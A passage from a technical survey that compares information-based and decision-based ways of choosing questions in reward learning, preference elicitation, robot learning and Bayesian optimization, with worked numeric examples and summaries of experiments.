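where n(e) is the number of times the learner expects to act in e. This assumes that the robot cannot ask again later. If it can do so just as cheaply, it can save the question about the cherry until it reaches the second kitchen.

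Supporters of the decision-based approach see this as a reason not to learn the whole utility function. Braziunas and Boutilier write that complete preference information is burdensome to collect and usually unnecessary for an optimal decision. Wilde and colleagues illustrate the point with 3,000 random sets of weights for their car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, because many different weights produced similar driving. Lindner and colleagues add that a learner need not identify the best of several policies if their returns are nearly equal.

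Supporters of information gain reply that the reason to learn a reward function, and not just a policy, is to use it in new settings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes researchers inferring rewards from expert demonstrations and using them to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings. If the reward function's use isn't yet known, Lazzati and Metelli suggest using the distance between the estimated and true reward functions as the loss. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) likewise chooses questions to shrink the set of possible utility functions, ideally to one.

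Learning everything that one environment can reveal about rewards may not be enough to choose well in another. Suppose a robot steps onto ice and is equally likely to reach the bank or fall into the water. Demonstrations can at best show the average reward of the step. An average of 1 could mean 4 for the bank and −2 for the water, or the reverse. If the ice is later firm enough for the robot to reach the bank every time, the step is worth 4 in one case and −2 in the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on where an action leads, this ambiguity can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently.

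One remedy is to let the learner choose the environment as part of its question. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses where an expert will demonstrate a task. Demonstrations in an environment reveal exactly the aspects of the reward that affect the best behaviour there, so choosing the environment with the most left to reveal also reduces the learner's worst regret across all the environments on its list. Some of the mazes it chose had no reachable goal. An expert wandering evenly through such a maze showed that no ordinary square was better than another, which was useful in other mazes.

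Pursuing information serves the decision well here, but this depends on the designer's list of environments. Villin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret in an environment that is not on the list. One part of that limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other part comes from aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals, so more demonstrations cannot reduce it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a known bound on the weights and a known level of noise in the expert's behaviour.

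Ellis and colleagues take a middle position. The designer defines when two reward functions count as alike, for example when they rank the paths in a robot's future workplace in the same order. The learner then asks questions to rule out reward functions that differ in that sense, even if it can ask them only in a simulator. The designer has to know roughly what the workplace will be like, but not which decisions the robot will face there.

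Knowing the weights perfectly would guarantee the best behaviour everywhere, but knowing them approximately may not help much. When Wilde and colleagues moved their car to new traffic situations, the regret of its paths there had a correlation of 0.92 with their regret in the original situation, but only 0.28 with the error in the weights. In another simulation, a robot crossed a building with 18 areas that its user wanted it to seek out or avoid, and neither measure predicted how well it would do on a new route. Each weight there concerned a single area, so preferences learned on one route could give little information about areas that only another route would cross.

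## Evidence from preference elicitation and robot learning

Researchers have tried both criteria on programs that advise people and on robots that learn how people want them to behave. The early advisory programs chose questions by how much the answers were expected to improve their advice. Robot researchers began with questions that reduce uncertainty about a person's preference weights, and around 2020 several groups compared these with questions chosen to improve the robot's behaviour.

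### Advice for a patient

A pregnant woman considering a test for Down's syndrome has to weigh what the test would tell her against the risk that it causes a miscarriage. One test, chorionic villus sampling, is more accurate than amniocentesis and can be done earlier in the pregnancy, but it carries a higher risk. Doctors had often recommended testing to all women over 35. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, wanted advice that depended on each woman's own utilities. Their model had more than 70 possible outcomes, far too many to ask a woman a long series of standard gambles about each one.

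Their program starts with a prior over utility functions, which a database of earlier patients can supply. It finds the best strategy under its current beliefs and estimates the expected regret of recommending it. If that regret is below a set threshold, it stops. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates its beliefs and repeats the process. A conventional interviewer keeps varying the odds for one outcome until the patient is indifferent, whereas this program can move to a different outcome after every answer.

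The probability in a gamble can be any number between 0 and 1, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that the program needs to check only a few values when the utilities of different outcomes are independent. The most valuable probability is always at a point where two strategies tie. Suppose a patient can take a drug that leaves a permanent side effect, or have an operation with a 70% chance of a full cure and a 30% chance of death. A cure has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and life with the side effect is equally likely to have any utility in between. Without asking the patient a question, the program recommends the operation, because its expected utility is 0.7 and the drug's is 0.5.

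Asking whether the side effect's utility is above 0.5 gives 1 bit of information and is worth 0.025. Asking whether it is above 0.7 gives only 0.88 bits but is worth 0.045, as much as knowing the utility exactly. The better question amounts to asking the patient which treatment they would choose.

This program is myopic, so it can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treated the whole interview as one planning problem. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model for planning when the planner can't observe the state of the world directly.) Here the hidden state is the person's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step the learner either asks a question q, at a cost c(q), or takes a final action. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the value of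 having beliefs b is

V(b) = max( maxₐ E( u(a) | b ), max_q [ E( V(b after the answer) ) − c(q) ] ).

The penalty for asking also determines when the learner should stop. The earlier learner who is 80% sure that A is right can gain 0.026 by asking for one opinion, then a second only if the first favours B. This plan takes 1.38 opinions on average. If the penalty is 0.01 per opinion, the net gain is about 0.012, and the learner should start asking. If it is 0.02, the plan produces a net loss. A myopic learner would ask nothing in either case.

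Utilities and gambles both vary continuously in these problems, so nobody can calculate V exactly. Boutilier proposed approximating it in advance so that the program could respond quickly during the interview.

### The best options to show are also the best to ask about

An online shop that displays several laptops is making a recommendation, but it also learns about the customer's tastes from the one they pick. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that the same set can serve both aims best when customers choose without error and the learner values the next question by how much it improves the decision. This holds even though the laptops most likely to please the customer need not be the ones that reveal most about their tastes.

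To see why, let S be a set of k options. Its worth as a recommendation is the expected utility of the customer's favourite in it:

Rec(S) = E( max over x in S of u(x) ).

Its worth as a question is the expected utility of what the learner would recommend after hearing which option the customer likes best:

Ask(S) = Σ P(customer picks x) × maxₐ E( u(a) | customer picks x ).

Ask(S) is never lower than Rec(S), because the learner can always hand over the option that the customer picked. For any question S, let S′ be the set of recommendations that the learner would make after each possible answer. A customer who chose directly from S′ would do at least as well as one who received the recommendation matched to their answer, so Rec(S′) is at least Ask(S). The best recommendation set is therefore worth as much as the best question, and is itself a best question. The learner also gains nothing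 by asking about imaginary products, since S′ contains only options that it could recommend.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives an example with four laptops: one is fast with a poor battery, one is slow with an excellent battery, and two are in between. Half of the customers care only about speed and half only about battery life. Each middling laptop has an expected utility of 0.55, and each extreme one has 0.525. A shop that displays the two laptops with the highest expected utility shows the middling pair, and the customer's choice is worth 0.6 on average, compared with 1 if the shop shows the extreme pair.

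All the pairs are equally good questions here, because any of them reveals which kind of customer is choosing. A good question therefore isn't necessarily a good recommendation. The theorem only guarantees that the best recommendation is also a best question, so a shop that searches for the best recommendation doesn't have to search for a question separately.

If customers make mistakes but pick each inferior option with the same small probability, the result still holds for sets of up to k options. Under the Bradley–Terry model it holds only approximately. Let γ multiply the utility difference in the logistic formula, so that a higher γ means fewer mistakes. A customer choosing between two options whose utilities differ by z then loses an average of z / (1 + exp(γz)) in utility through mistakes. This loss is never more than about 0.279/γ, because mistakes lose little utility when the difference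 is small and are rare when it is large. When used as a question, the best pair to recommend falls short of the best question by at most the same amount.

That guarantee can be too weak to help. In another of their examples, five products have utilities between 0 and 1, depending on one unknown weight. With γ = 10, the same pair is best to recommend and to ask about, and the question is worth 0.112. With γ = 1, as in the model of the guest's noisy answers, the best pair to recommend is worth only 0.005 as a question, while another pair is worth 0.020. The guarantee permits a shortfall of 0.279, many times the value of any question. A learner that maximised information would have chosen the right pair here, because the two products in that pair differ most across the possible weights, so customers answer most reliably.

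This saves time because the learner can score a recommendation set without searching for the best action after every possible answer. It can also build the set one option at a time, a shortcut that achieves at least 75% of the best possible value for a pair when answers are error-free. On a database of 187 student flats, choosing three flats to show took 98 seconds by exhaustive search and 0.07 seconds with the shortcut.

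When each question compared two flats, the learner found a simulated tenant's best flat after roughly 10 to 15 questions. The tests favoured the learner because the researchers drew the tenants' utilities from the same distribution it used as its prior. The tests show that value-based questions are practical, but they included no method that chose questions by entropy, so they don't show that value-based questions are better than questions chosen for their information.

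### Robots that ask people to compare paths

The same score can be used to choose what a robot shows its owner. According to Viappiani and Boutilier, Riad Akrour and colleagues applied it in 2012 to pairs of robot trajectories. But an influential series of robot experiments aimed instead to learn the weights a person puts on features such as speed and distance from other cars.

In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan and colleagues chose comparisons by *volume removal*. The volume is what remains of the prior after the learner multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability of the answer, without rescaling. For an answer y, the total that remains is P(y | q), the probability that the learner gave to that answer beforehand. The expected remaining volume is therefore

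Σ P(y | q)²,

and the learner picks the query that makes it smallest. If people never make mistakes, this is sensible: the best question rules out half of the possible weights whatever the answer.

When answers are noisy, the formula favors questions nobody can answer. If a robot shows its owner two identical paths, each answer has a probability of 1/2, and the expected remaining volume is 1/2, the lowest possible for a comparison. The robot would choose this useless question over one that the owner always answers truthfully but whose two answers have predicted probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves an expected volume of 0.52. Erdem Bıyık and colleagues demonstrated a failure of volume removal in 2019 and proposed using information gain instead. Lindner and colleagues also found that volume removal often got stuck in their experiments.

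Information gain avoids the problem because it subtracts the noise in the answer. Suppose the owner is equally likely to prefer either of two paths. Comparing them gives 0.72 bits if their rewards differ by 3, 0.16 bits if they differ by 1, and none if the paths are identical. Volume removal scores all three comparisons the same. Bıyık and colleagues argued that information gain also produces questions that are easier to answer, which fits these numbers.

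### Asking about the most costly confusion

Information gain can still lead a robot to ask about weights that don't affect its path, so Wilde and colleagues proposed comparing two paths that would be costly to confuse. Their method takes two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, and finds the best path for each, P₁ and P₂. It scores the pair as

P(w₁ | answers) × P(w₂ | answers) × [ r(P₁, w₂) + r(P₂, w₁) ],

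where r(P₁, w₂) is the ratio by which Wilde and colleagues measure regret, for a robot that takes P₁ when the true weights are w₂. A pair scores highly if both sets of weights are plausible and each path would be a bad choice under the other set.

This score is based on decisions, but it is not the value of information, because it does not measure how much the answer would improve the final path. It also does not account for how many plausible weights support each path. Suppose that of 100 equally plausible sets of weights, 50 favour path A, 49 favour B and one favours C. If confusing A with C is slightly worse than confusing A with B, the robot asks about A and C, even though C is very unlikely to be right.

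Wilde and colleagues compared the method with Bıyık's information-based one on three simulated tasks, asking 10 questions in each of 200 runs per task. The first was the simple driving problem from the earlier research, with four features. The second added features such as acceleration and the smallest gap to the other car. The third was crossing a building with 18 marked areas, which gave the robot 19 weights to learn.

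| Task | Error in the weights | Error in the path | Correct answers: regret / information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple driving | Lower with information | About equal | 94% / 84% |
| Driving with more features | High with both | Lower with regret | 96% / 92% |
| Mobile robot | High with both | Lower with regret | 99% / 99% |

In the larger driving task, the regret method's typical path error was close to 0 by the eighth question, while the information method still had a median error of about 0.05 after ten. With the mobile robot, the regret method found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. The information method's median error reached 0 after eight questions, but its average error was still about 0.15 because some runs had large errors.

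The choice of error measure affects this comparison. The information method selects questions to learn the weights, and it had the smaller weight error in the simple driving task. The regret method selects questions using almost the same cost ratio that defines the path error. But path error is the better measure when the robot will do the task it was trained on, because the robot's owner experiences the path and never sees the weights. Even by weight error, the information method had no clear advantage on the two larger tasks.

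The two methods did not always choose from the same questions. In the driving tasks, the information method chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths, and the regret method chose from pairs of paths that were each optimal for some weights. Wilde and colleagues report that giving the information method optimal paths did not change the driving results. In the mobile robot task, the information method performed very badly with random paths, so they gave both methods the same paths. The regret method's advantage on that task therefore can't be due to better candidate paths.

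Simulated users gave all the answers, following a logistic model in which larger differences in cost lead to fewer mistakes. The figures for correct answers therefore depend on this model and don't measure how well people would do. A pair of paths with very different costs is easy by definition in the model, but a person watching two videos might still find it hard to judge. Wilde and colleagues recommended a study with real users.

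The regret method assumed that every answer had the same 85% chance of being right, although the simulated users' accuracy depended on the question. It still did well, at least when the mistakes were the fairly mild ones that a logistic model produces.

### A robot that learns while it works

An underwater robot can take photographs much faster than it can send them to the surface, so it has to choose which ones a scientist should label as interesting while also deciding where to go next. Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020), in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, designed a score for this problem that closely follows the definition of value of information.

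For each unlabelled photograph, the robot imagines that the scientist calls it interesting, retrains its model of the scientist's interests and plans a new route. It then does the same for the label "not interesting". The photograph's score is

E( R(new route) − R(current route) ),

where R is the predicted number of interesting observations, calculated with the imagined label in both cases. Suppose the robot expects three interesting photographs on the left and two on the right. A label for a picture of a sponge is equally likely to raise the estimate for the right to four or lower it to zero. The robot would turn right only after the first answer, so the label is worth 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5 photographs.

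Jamieson and colleagues tested this score against random choice, evenly spaced choice and an information-based score. They simulated missions of 300 steps on artificial maps and on a map of a real coral reef, and varied the delay between sending a photograph and receiving its label. A computer supplied the labels in place of the scientist. Each average for the artificial maps came from 1,080 missions.

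The value-based robot collected at least as much reward as every competitor at every delay, and up to 17% more than the next best. Its advantage was small when labels came so quickly that the scientist could label almost everything, or so slowly that the robot learned little before the mission ended. But the information-based robot better predicted which places the scientist would find interesting, so each method did best on the measure it was designed for. A scientist who wants good photographs from today's mission should prefer the value-based robot, though one who wants a model for later missions has a reason to prefer the information-based one.

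The information-based score only approximated Lindley's. It measured how much a label would reduce uncertainty about similar images according to a single fitted model, without averaging over all the models consistent with the data. A better approximation might have narrowed the gap in reward. The value-based score was also approximate, because the robot retrained a single model and planned only five movements at a time.

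### Information about a difference in reward

*Information Directed Reward Learning*, or IDRL, uses the formula of one school for the purpose of the other. Lindner and colleagues keep information gain but measure it on a quantity that matters for the robot's choice. Their method works in two steps. It first finds the two policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in total reward is most uncertain:

maximise H( G(π₁) − G(π₂) ),

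where G(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn. It then asks the question that gives the most information about that difference.

Measuring information about the difference helps to account for the stakes, which information about the best policy alone would ignore. In the earlier hotel example, the friend's answer gave no information about which hotel was better, but it gave 1 bit about the difference between them, so it would count as useful under IDRL.

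In a linear model with normally distributed beliefs, IDRL's second step is the same as a weighted-trace design. Let f₁ and f₂ list how often each policy is expected to visit each place, and let S be the covariance matrix of the rewards there after the question. The remaining variance of the difference is

(f₁ − f₂)ᵀ S (f₁ − f₂) = trace(WS), with W = (f₁ − f₂)(f₁ − f₂)ᵀ.

The question that minimises this variance also gives the most information about the difference. For the robot that collects food, the cherry's entry in f₁ − f₂ is zero because both routes pass it, so learning its rating in isolation doesn't change the score. The designer doesn't have to specify W, because the two policies determine it.

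The first step is less closely tied to the decision. It selects the most uncertain difference between two policies, even if one is almost certainly better, in which case no answer is likely to change the choice. IDRL reduces this risk by considering only plausible candidates, which it finds through Thompson sampling. It draws reward functions at random from its current beliefs and finds a good policy for each.

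Lindner and colleagues first tested IDRL on small grids and on the simple driving problem, repeating each experiment 30 times. On both, it found better policies with fewer questions than the competing methods, including Wilde's regret method in the driving problem. Its advantage over ordinary information gain in driving was small, consistent with the near tie that Wilde and colleagues had found. The driving problem has so few weights that most information about them probably also helps the robot drive.

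The gap was much larger in a task where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The robot could ask for 20 ratings of short clips. The table shows final regret for two robot bodies, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", when the robot updated IDRL's list of candidate policies 20 times or only once.

| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
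| IDRL, 20 updates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions for their information about the whole reward worked no better than choosing them at random. That method spread its questions along the corridor, whereas IDRL began with questions near the starting point and moved farther along as the robot's policy improved. All the methods chose from clips produced in the same way, so IDRL's advantage came from which clips it chose. IDRL did not necessarily learn a more accurate reward function overall. As with Wilde's experiments, comparing only the learned rewards would have missed most of the benefit.

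Lindner and colleagues designed the corridor task themselves because the standard ones were too easy for this kind of model. The corridor task has large areas that are irrelevant to the robot's next improvement, so it suits a method that can ignore them. Results were more mixed on eight standard movement tasks, where a neural network learned the reward from 1,400 comparisons per run. IDRL learned faster on average, but it did worse than random questions on a few tasks, including one with a running "half-cheetah". IDRL also had a wider choice of clips than the other methods, and taking that away usually made its results worse.

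IDRL also needed more computing time. A run on these standard tasks took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the simpler methods. In the corridor with the swimmer, the full version took about 40 hours and the simpler methods two or three. The extra computation can be worthwhile if an expert's time is scarce, but Lindner and colleagues simulated all the answers, so the tests did not show how much expert time the method would save in practice.

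IDRL also looks for a good policy in a single environment. The IDRL paper warns that the learned reward function may not transfer well to other environments, and suggests aiming for policies that do well across a range of them. The 2024 method by Ellis and colleagues is a step towards this, because it lets the designer define which differences in behaviour matter. Robot researchers still use ordinary information gain, as Merker and colleagues did in 2026 to choose comparisons for their robot arm.

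## Evidence from Bayesian optimization

Researchers often have to find the best of many designs when each one takes time and money to test. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for a new material, which typically involves 5 to 15 choices about composition, temperature and other conditions. A single test can take days or weeks and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, so researchers explore less than 0.1% of the possible designs. Bayesian optimization is a set of methods for choosing which design to test next. It allows a fairly clean comparison of the two schools, because researchers can keep the same model of how a design affects the result and change only the score that ranks the tests.

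Each query evaluates the unknown function f at an input x, and after the last query the learner chooses one input. The *simple regret* is the maximum of f minus its value at the chosen input.

### Predicting values between the tests

The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, which gives a joint normal distribution to the values of f at any finite set of inputs. A *kernel* k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is

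k(x, x′) = s² exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² ),

which makes the values at nearby inputs similar. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the similarity fades.

Suppose the prior mean is 0, s and ℓ are both 1, and an exact test at x = 0 gives a value of 2. The model then predicts a mean of 2k(x, 0) at any other input, with a variance of 1 − k(x, 0)². At x = 1 the mean is 1.21 and the standard deviation is 0.80. At x = 3 they are 0.02 and 1.00, almost the same as before the test.

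An acquisition function turns these predictions into a score for each possible test. *Expected improvement*, one of the most widely used, is the average amount by which the new value will beat the best value so far:

EI(x) = E( max( f(x) − f_best, 0 ) ).

If the model predicts a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ at x, this equals

EI(x) = (μ − f_best) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − f_best)/σ,

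where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. A high mean raises the score, and so does a high standard deviation. In the example, expected improvement is 0.068 at x = 1 and 0.009 at x = 3.

The knowledge gradient, which Frazier, Powell and Dayanik described in 2008, is the value of information for a learner who must name one input:

KG(x) = E( max over x′ of μ_new(x′) ) − max over x′ of μ(x′).

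Here μ is the current predicted mean and μ_new is the predicted mean after the test. The best input after the test may be one the learner has never tried.

### The best input and the best value

Information-based methods ask how much a test would reveal about the optimum. Let x* be the best input and f* the value there. Hennig and Schuler (2011), in *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization*, chose the test with the most information about x*:

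ES(x) = H(x*) − E( H(x* | y) ).

We can see what the model implies about x* by drawing many functions from the Gaussian process and noting where each one has its optimum. Hennig and Schuler used a faster approximation on about 50 candidate points, but their program still took around ten seconds to choose a test. *Predictive entropy search* (2014) speeds this up by using the second form of the information formula, which uses entropies of the test result.

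Zi Wang and Stefanie Jegelka proposed *max-value entropy search* in 2017, which replaces x* with f*:

MES(x) = H(f*) − E( H(f* | y) ).

This is easier to compute because f* is a single number, however many dimensions x has.

A small example shows how these targets differ. A baker wants the flour that makes the best bread and has time for one more test loaf. Tasters have given plain flour a score of 10. Rye is equally likely to score 9 or 11. Spelt has an 80% chance of scoring 0 and a 5% chance each of scoring 12, 13, 14 or 15. Acorn flour is equally likely to get any whole score from 1 to 8. The scores are exact and independent.

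| Test loaf | Information about all the scores (bits) | Information about the best flour (bits) | Information about the best score (bits) | Expected improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rye | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Spelt | 1.12 | 0.72 | 1.12 | 0.7 |
| Acorn | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A baker who wants to learn the whole function from flours to scores tests acorn flour, even though it can't make the best bread. Testing rye gives the most information about which flour is best, because it shows whether rye is better than plain flour, which is a close call. Testing spelt gives the most information about the best score, because if the spelt loaf succeeds, the baker will know that score exactly. Spelt also has the highest expected improvement, and the knowledge gradient gives the same figures.

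The last two columns don't always agree. If the four good scores for spelt were 11.2, 11.4, 11.6 and 11.8, the information figures would stay the same, but the expected improvement from testing spelt would drop to 0.3. The baker should then test rye, although spelt would still give more information about the best score.

### Three attempts to unite the scores

Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues applied DeGroot's generalised entropies to this problem in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (2022). They proved that the familiar scores follow from one formula and differ only in the learner's final action and loss. A learner who reports a probability distribution over x* or f* and is scored with a logarithmic penalty should use entropy search. A learner who can choose any input and receives its value should use the knowledge gradient, and one who must choose from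 the inputs already tested should use expected improvement.

That restriction can matter a lot. Suppose the baker knows that oat flour will score exactly 12 but has never baked with it. Testing it has an expected improvement of 2, because that measure assumes the baker must test oat flour before serving it. The same test has a knowledge gradient of 0, because that measure allows the baker to serve oat bread straight away. The knowledge gradient can also be the higher of the two. If acorn flour would score 5 or more if and only if rye would score 11, a test of acorn flour would have a knowledge gradient of 0.5 and an expected improvement of 0.

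The proof for expected improvement requires the list of allowed actions to grow with every test. Unlike the other scores, expected improvement is therefore not a reduction in one fixed measure of uncertainty.

The framework is also useful for designing new scores. In one experiment, Neiswanger and colleagues looked for five places that had high vaccination rates and were far apart. A score built for this task did better than the knowledge gradient, which is designed to find a single best place. On a test function with several peaks, queries chosen with the new score were spread over five of them, while most of those chosen with the knowledge gradient were at the highest. Choosing a query took 6.9 seconds with the new score, 6.6 with the knowledge gradient and 0.5 with expected improvement. These results support matching the score to the task, but the competing methods were general-purpose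 ones that nobody had adapted to it.

Cheng, Papenmeier and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Entropy Search and Expected Improvement in Bayesian Optimization*, found a more surprising link. Let g be any guess at the distribution of f* after the test. The information about f* is then at least

H(f*) + E( log g(f* | y) ).

Suppose the tests have no noise, and let m be the larger of the new value and the best value so far. The true maximum can't be below m. If g treats the gap between f* and m as exponential with rate λ, then

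E( log g ) = log λ − λ E(f*) + λ E(m).

Only the last term depends on where the learner tests, and E(m) is expected improvement plus a constant. A learner who uses expected improvement therefore maximises a lower bound on the information about the best value.

The theorem does not make the two scores equivalent, because a test that maximises a lower limit on the information need not maximise the information itself. For the baker with the weaker spelt loaves, the two scores choose different flours even though the tests are exact. The exponential guess is also crude because it always makes the smallest gap the most likely one, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that the true distribution can peak some way above m. They proposed a more flexible guess based on the gamma distribution, called VES-Gamma, which includes expected improvement as a special case.

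The third attempt adds the two quantities together. It comes from *active inference*, a theory that began in neuroscience and describes agents as seeking both information and preferred outcomes. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, score a test by

β × (information about s) − E( h(y) ),

where s is whatever the learner wants to know, h(y) estimates how bad the result y would be, and β is the price the learner will pay for information. With h set to zero and s set to x*, this is entropy search. Without the information term, a suitable h gives expected improvement.

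In general, this score penalizes a bad test result, which makes sense only if the result of the test matters in its own right. Suppose customers will eat the baker's test loaf, and h is the number of points by which it falls short of 15. Rye falls short by 5 points on average and spelt by 12.3. If s is the best score, the baker should test spelt only if a bit of information is worth more than 22.7 points. A baker who throws the test loaf away has no reason to subtract anything for a bad score.

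*Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this kind of learner both finds the truth and limits its losses. The main condition is that β must be large enough that at least one available test scores zero or more. The chosen test's expected estimated regret is then at most β times the information it provides. If the unknown s has finitely many possible values, the total expected information can't exceed the initial entropy H₀, so the total expected estimated regret can't exceed H₀ times the largest β.

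To prove that beliefs converge on the truth, the paper also assumes that wrong hypotheses predict worse results than the true one, by at least A on average. The learner can reduce the expected total probability of the wrong hypotheses to ε within about βH₀/(Aε) tests. With β = 1, H₀ = 2, A = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, that is 80 tests. If wrong hypotheses predict equally good results, A is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

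A second theorem puts an upper limit on the total regret over all the tests when f follows a Gaussian process. The limit includes the largest error in h at every step, so a persistent error of 1 point adds 1 point to it per test. Raising β makes the main condition easier to meet but also raises the limit. The theorems therefore show that too little curiosity is dangerous, but they don't show that a sum of information and value is better than the value of information alone.

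The experiments in *Pragmatic Curiosity* do not settle this either. Compared with a greedy method, using the combined score reduced the risk of a bad decision by up to 39% in a monitoring task, and raised the average number of new families of active drug molecules found from 2.00 to 9.75. But a greedy method is a much weaker baseline than one that accounts for the value of what it learns.

### Optimizing from a person's comparisons

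Sometimes the only way to measure f is to ask someone which of two options they prefer. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, studied engineers who can measure several properties of a design but can't say in advance how to trade them off. Their program shows an engineer two sets of outcomes and learns a utility function from the answers. It chooses the pair with the highest *expected utility of the best option*, or EUBO:

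EUBO(x₁, x₂) = E( max( f(x₁), f(x₂) ) ).

The expected utility of the best option (EUBO) is Viappiani and Boutilier's formula for the value of a recommendation set, so the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest one-step value of information if the person makes no mistakes. EUBO can be calculated exactly for two options with normally distributed utilities.

*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extended EUBO to questions with more than two options. If people's mistakes follow a logistic model, its guarantee for two options is the same as Viappiani and Boutilier's, but the guarantee gets weaker as options are added. The largest possible shortfall is about twice as big with four options as with two, and almost three times as big with six.

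Suppose a company's current design has a known utility of 10. Two new designs have independent utilities, each with an expected value of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. The company can ask a customer, who answers without error, to compare one new design with the current one or to compare the two new designs. The *qEI* column gives each question's score under a version of expected improvement for several inputs, which researchers often borrow for choosing questions.

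| Comparison | Information about the utilities (bits) | Information about the best design (bits) | qEI | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and new | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| New and new | 1 | 0.60 | 1.36 | 0.69 |

The company should include the current design in the comparison. EUBO scores this question at 10.76, against 10.69 for comparing the two new designs. Information about which design is best also ranks it higher, whereas information about all the utilities ranks the comparison of the new designs higher. qEI wrongly ranks that comparison higher too, by a wide margin, because it assumes that the company will observe the utilities directly. A customer who compares the two new designs doesn't say whether either is better than the current one.

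Astudillo and colleagues showed that this mistake can last forever, using a case in which two new options are either both better or both worse than a familiar one. A learner using qEI keeps comparing the new options with each other, so it never finds out whether to switch. If there is a 30% chance that they are better, and the best of them would be better by 1, the expected regret stays at 0.3 however many questions the learner asks.

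By contrast, they proved that the expected regret under qEUBO falls faster than 1/n after n questions. The theorem covers comparisons of two options from a finite list, and requires the person to choose the better one with a probability that stays above one half. The proof uses Shannon entropy, although the qEUBO score doesn't. Each question reduces the expected entropy of the person's ranking by at least a fixed multiple of the probability that the current recommendation is wrong. Since the ranking starts with finite entropy, the sum of those probabilities over all questions is finite. Choosing questions for the decision they improve therefore also gathers enough information to find the best option.

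Lin and colleagues compared EUBO with BALD, which chooses questions for their information about the whole utility function, in simulations where the simulated people chose the worse option 10% of the time. EUBO did at least as well as every competitor, and BALD was only slightly behind when both were limited to outcomes that the engineers could plausibly achieve. When EUBO searched a wider range, it wasted questions on impossible outcomes and did worse. The two scores probably performed so similarly on plausible outcomes because limiting the search to them already removes much irrelevant information.

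Astudillo and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing qEUBO with MPES, a method that seeks information about the best option. They used six problems, including one based on people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi and another based on 100 human judgements of which animation looked more like fire. After some random questions, each method chose 150 more for simulated people to answer. With two options per question, qEUBO had the lowest regret on every problem except the design of a car cab. Its lead was largest when the simulated people made few mistakes.

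Part of qEUBO's lead over MPES may come from computation. MPES has to approximate a difficult integral, and Astudillo and colleagues note that a poor approximation can make its choices worse. MPES also took longer to choose a question, between 12.7 and 24.8 seconds compared with 7.2 to 12.4 for qEUBO. The experiment is good evidence that qEUBO is the better method to use, but weaker evidence that seeking information about the best option is the wrong aim.

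### Judging by the final choice

These preference experiments measured success by the utility of the final recommendation, which EUBO is designed to raise. Decision-based scores don't always do better on that measure. Hennig and Schuler tested entropy search on 40 functions of two inputs, with slightly noisy measurements, and gave the competing Gaussian process methods the same model. After each test, every method named its best guess. Entropy search's simple regret levelled off at almost a tenth of expected improvement's, although entropy search does not aim directly at low regret.

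They suggest that noise may explain the gap. A lucky measurement makes the best value so far look better than it is, and expected improvement then explores too aggressively to find a better one. The experiment did not include the knowledge gradient, so the result is a reason for caution about expected improvement under noise, but not about value of information in general.

Cheng and colleagues found a different pattern in tests without noise. On four standard test functions, expected improvement was clearly better than max-value entropy search on one and slightly better on another. On four practical problems with 60 to 388 inputs, max-value entropy search was the best method for planning a rover's path but fell behind on two others, including a vehicle design problem. VES-Gamma was the best method or close to it on most problems in the study, but it took about 11 seconds per choice, compared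 with less than 2 for either older method.

A different measure of success can reverse the ranking. Hennig and Schuler also added up the shortfalls of all the tests, a total called the *cumulative regret*. *Probability of improvement*, which chooses the test most likely to beat the best value so far, did best on this measure, though it had been the worst of the Gaussian process methods at finding the optimum. It keeps testing inputs that already look good. This suits a doctor, because each test is a patient's treatment, but not an engineer who can discard failed prototypes.

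Hennig and Schuler did not compare the methods by how much uncertainty about the optimum remained, since entropy search would win by definition. Their experiments also did not measure how well each method learned the function away from its optimum, where a learner that seeks information about the whole function should have an advantage.

The results depended on the model as well as the score. When Hennig and Schuler drew 30 new functions from a different Gaussian process, with variations on many length scales instead of one, all the Gaussian process methods made larger errors, and entropy search was still ahead, but barely.

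## Evidence from choosing comparisons to train language models

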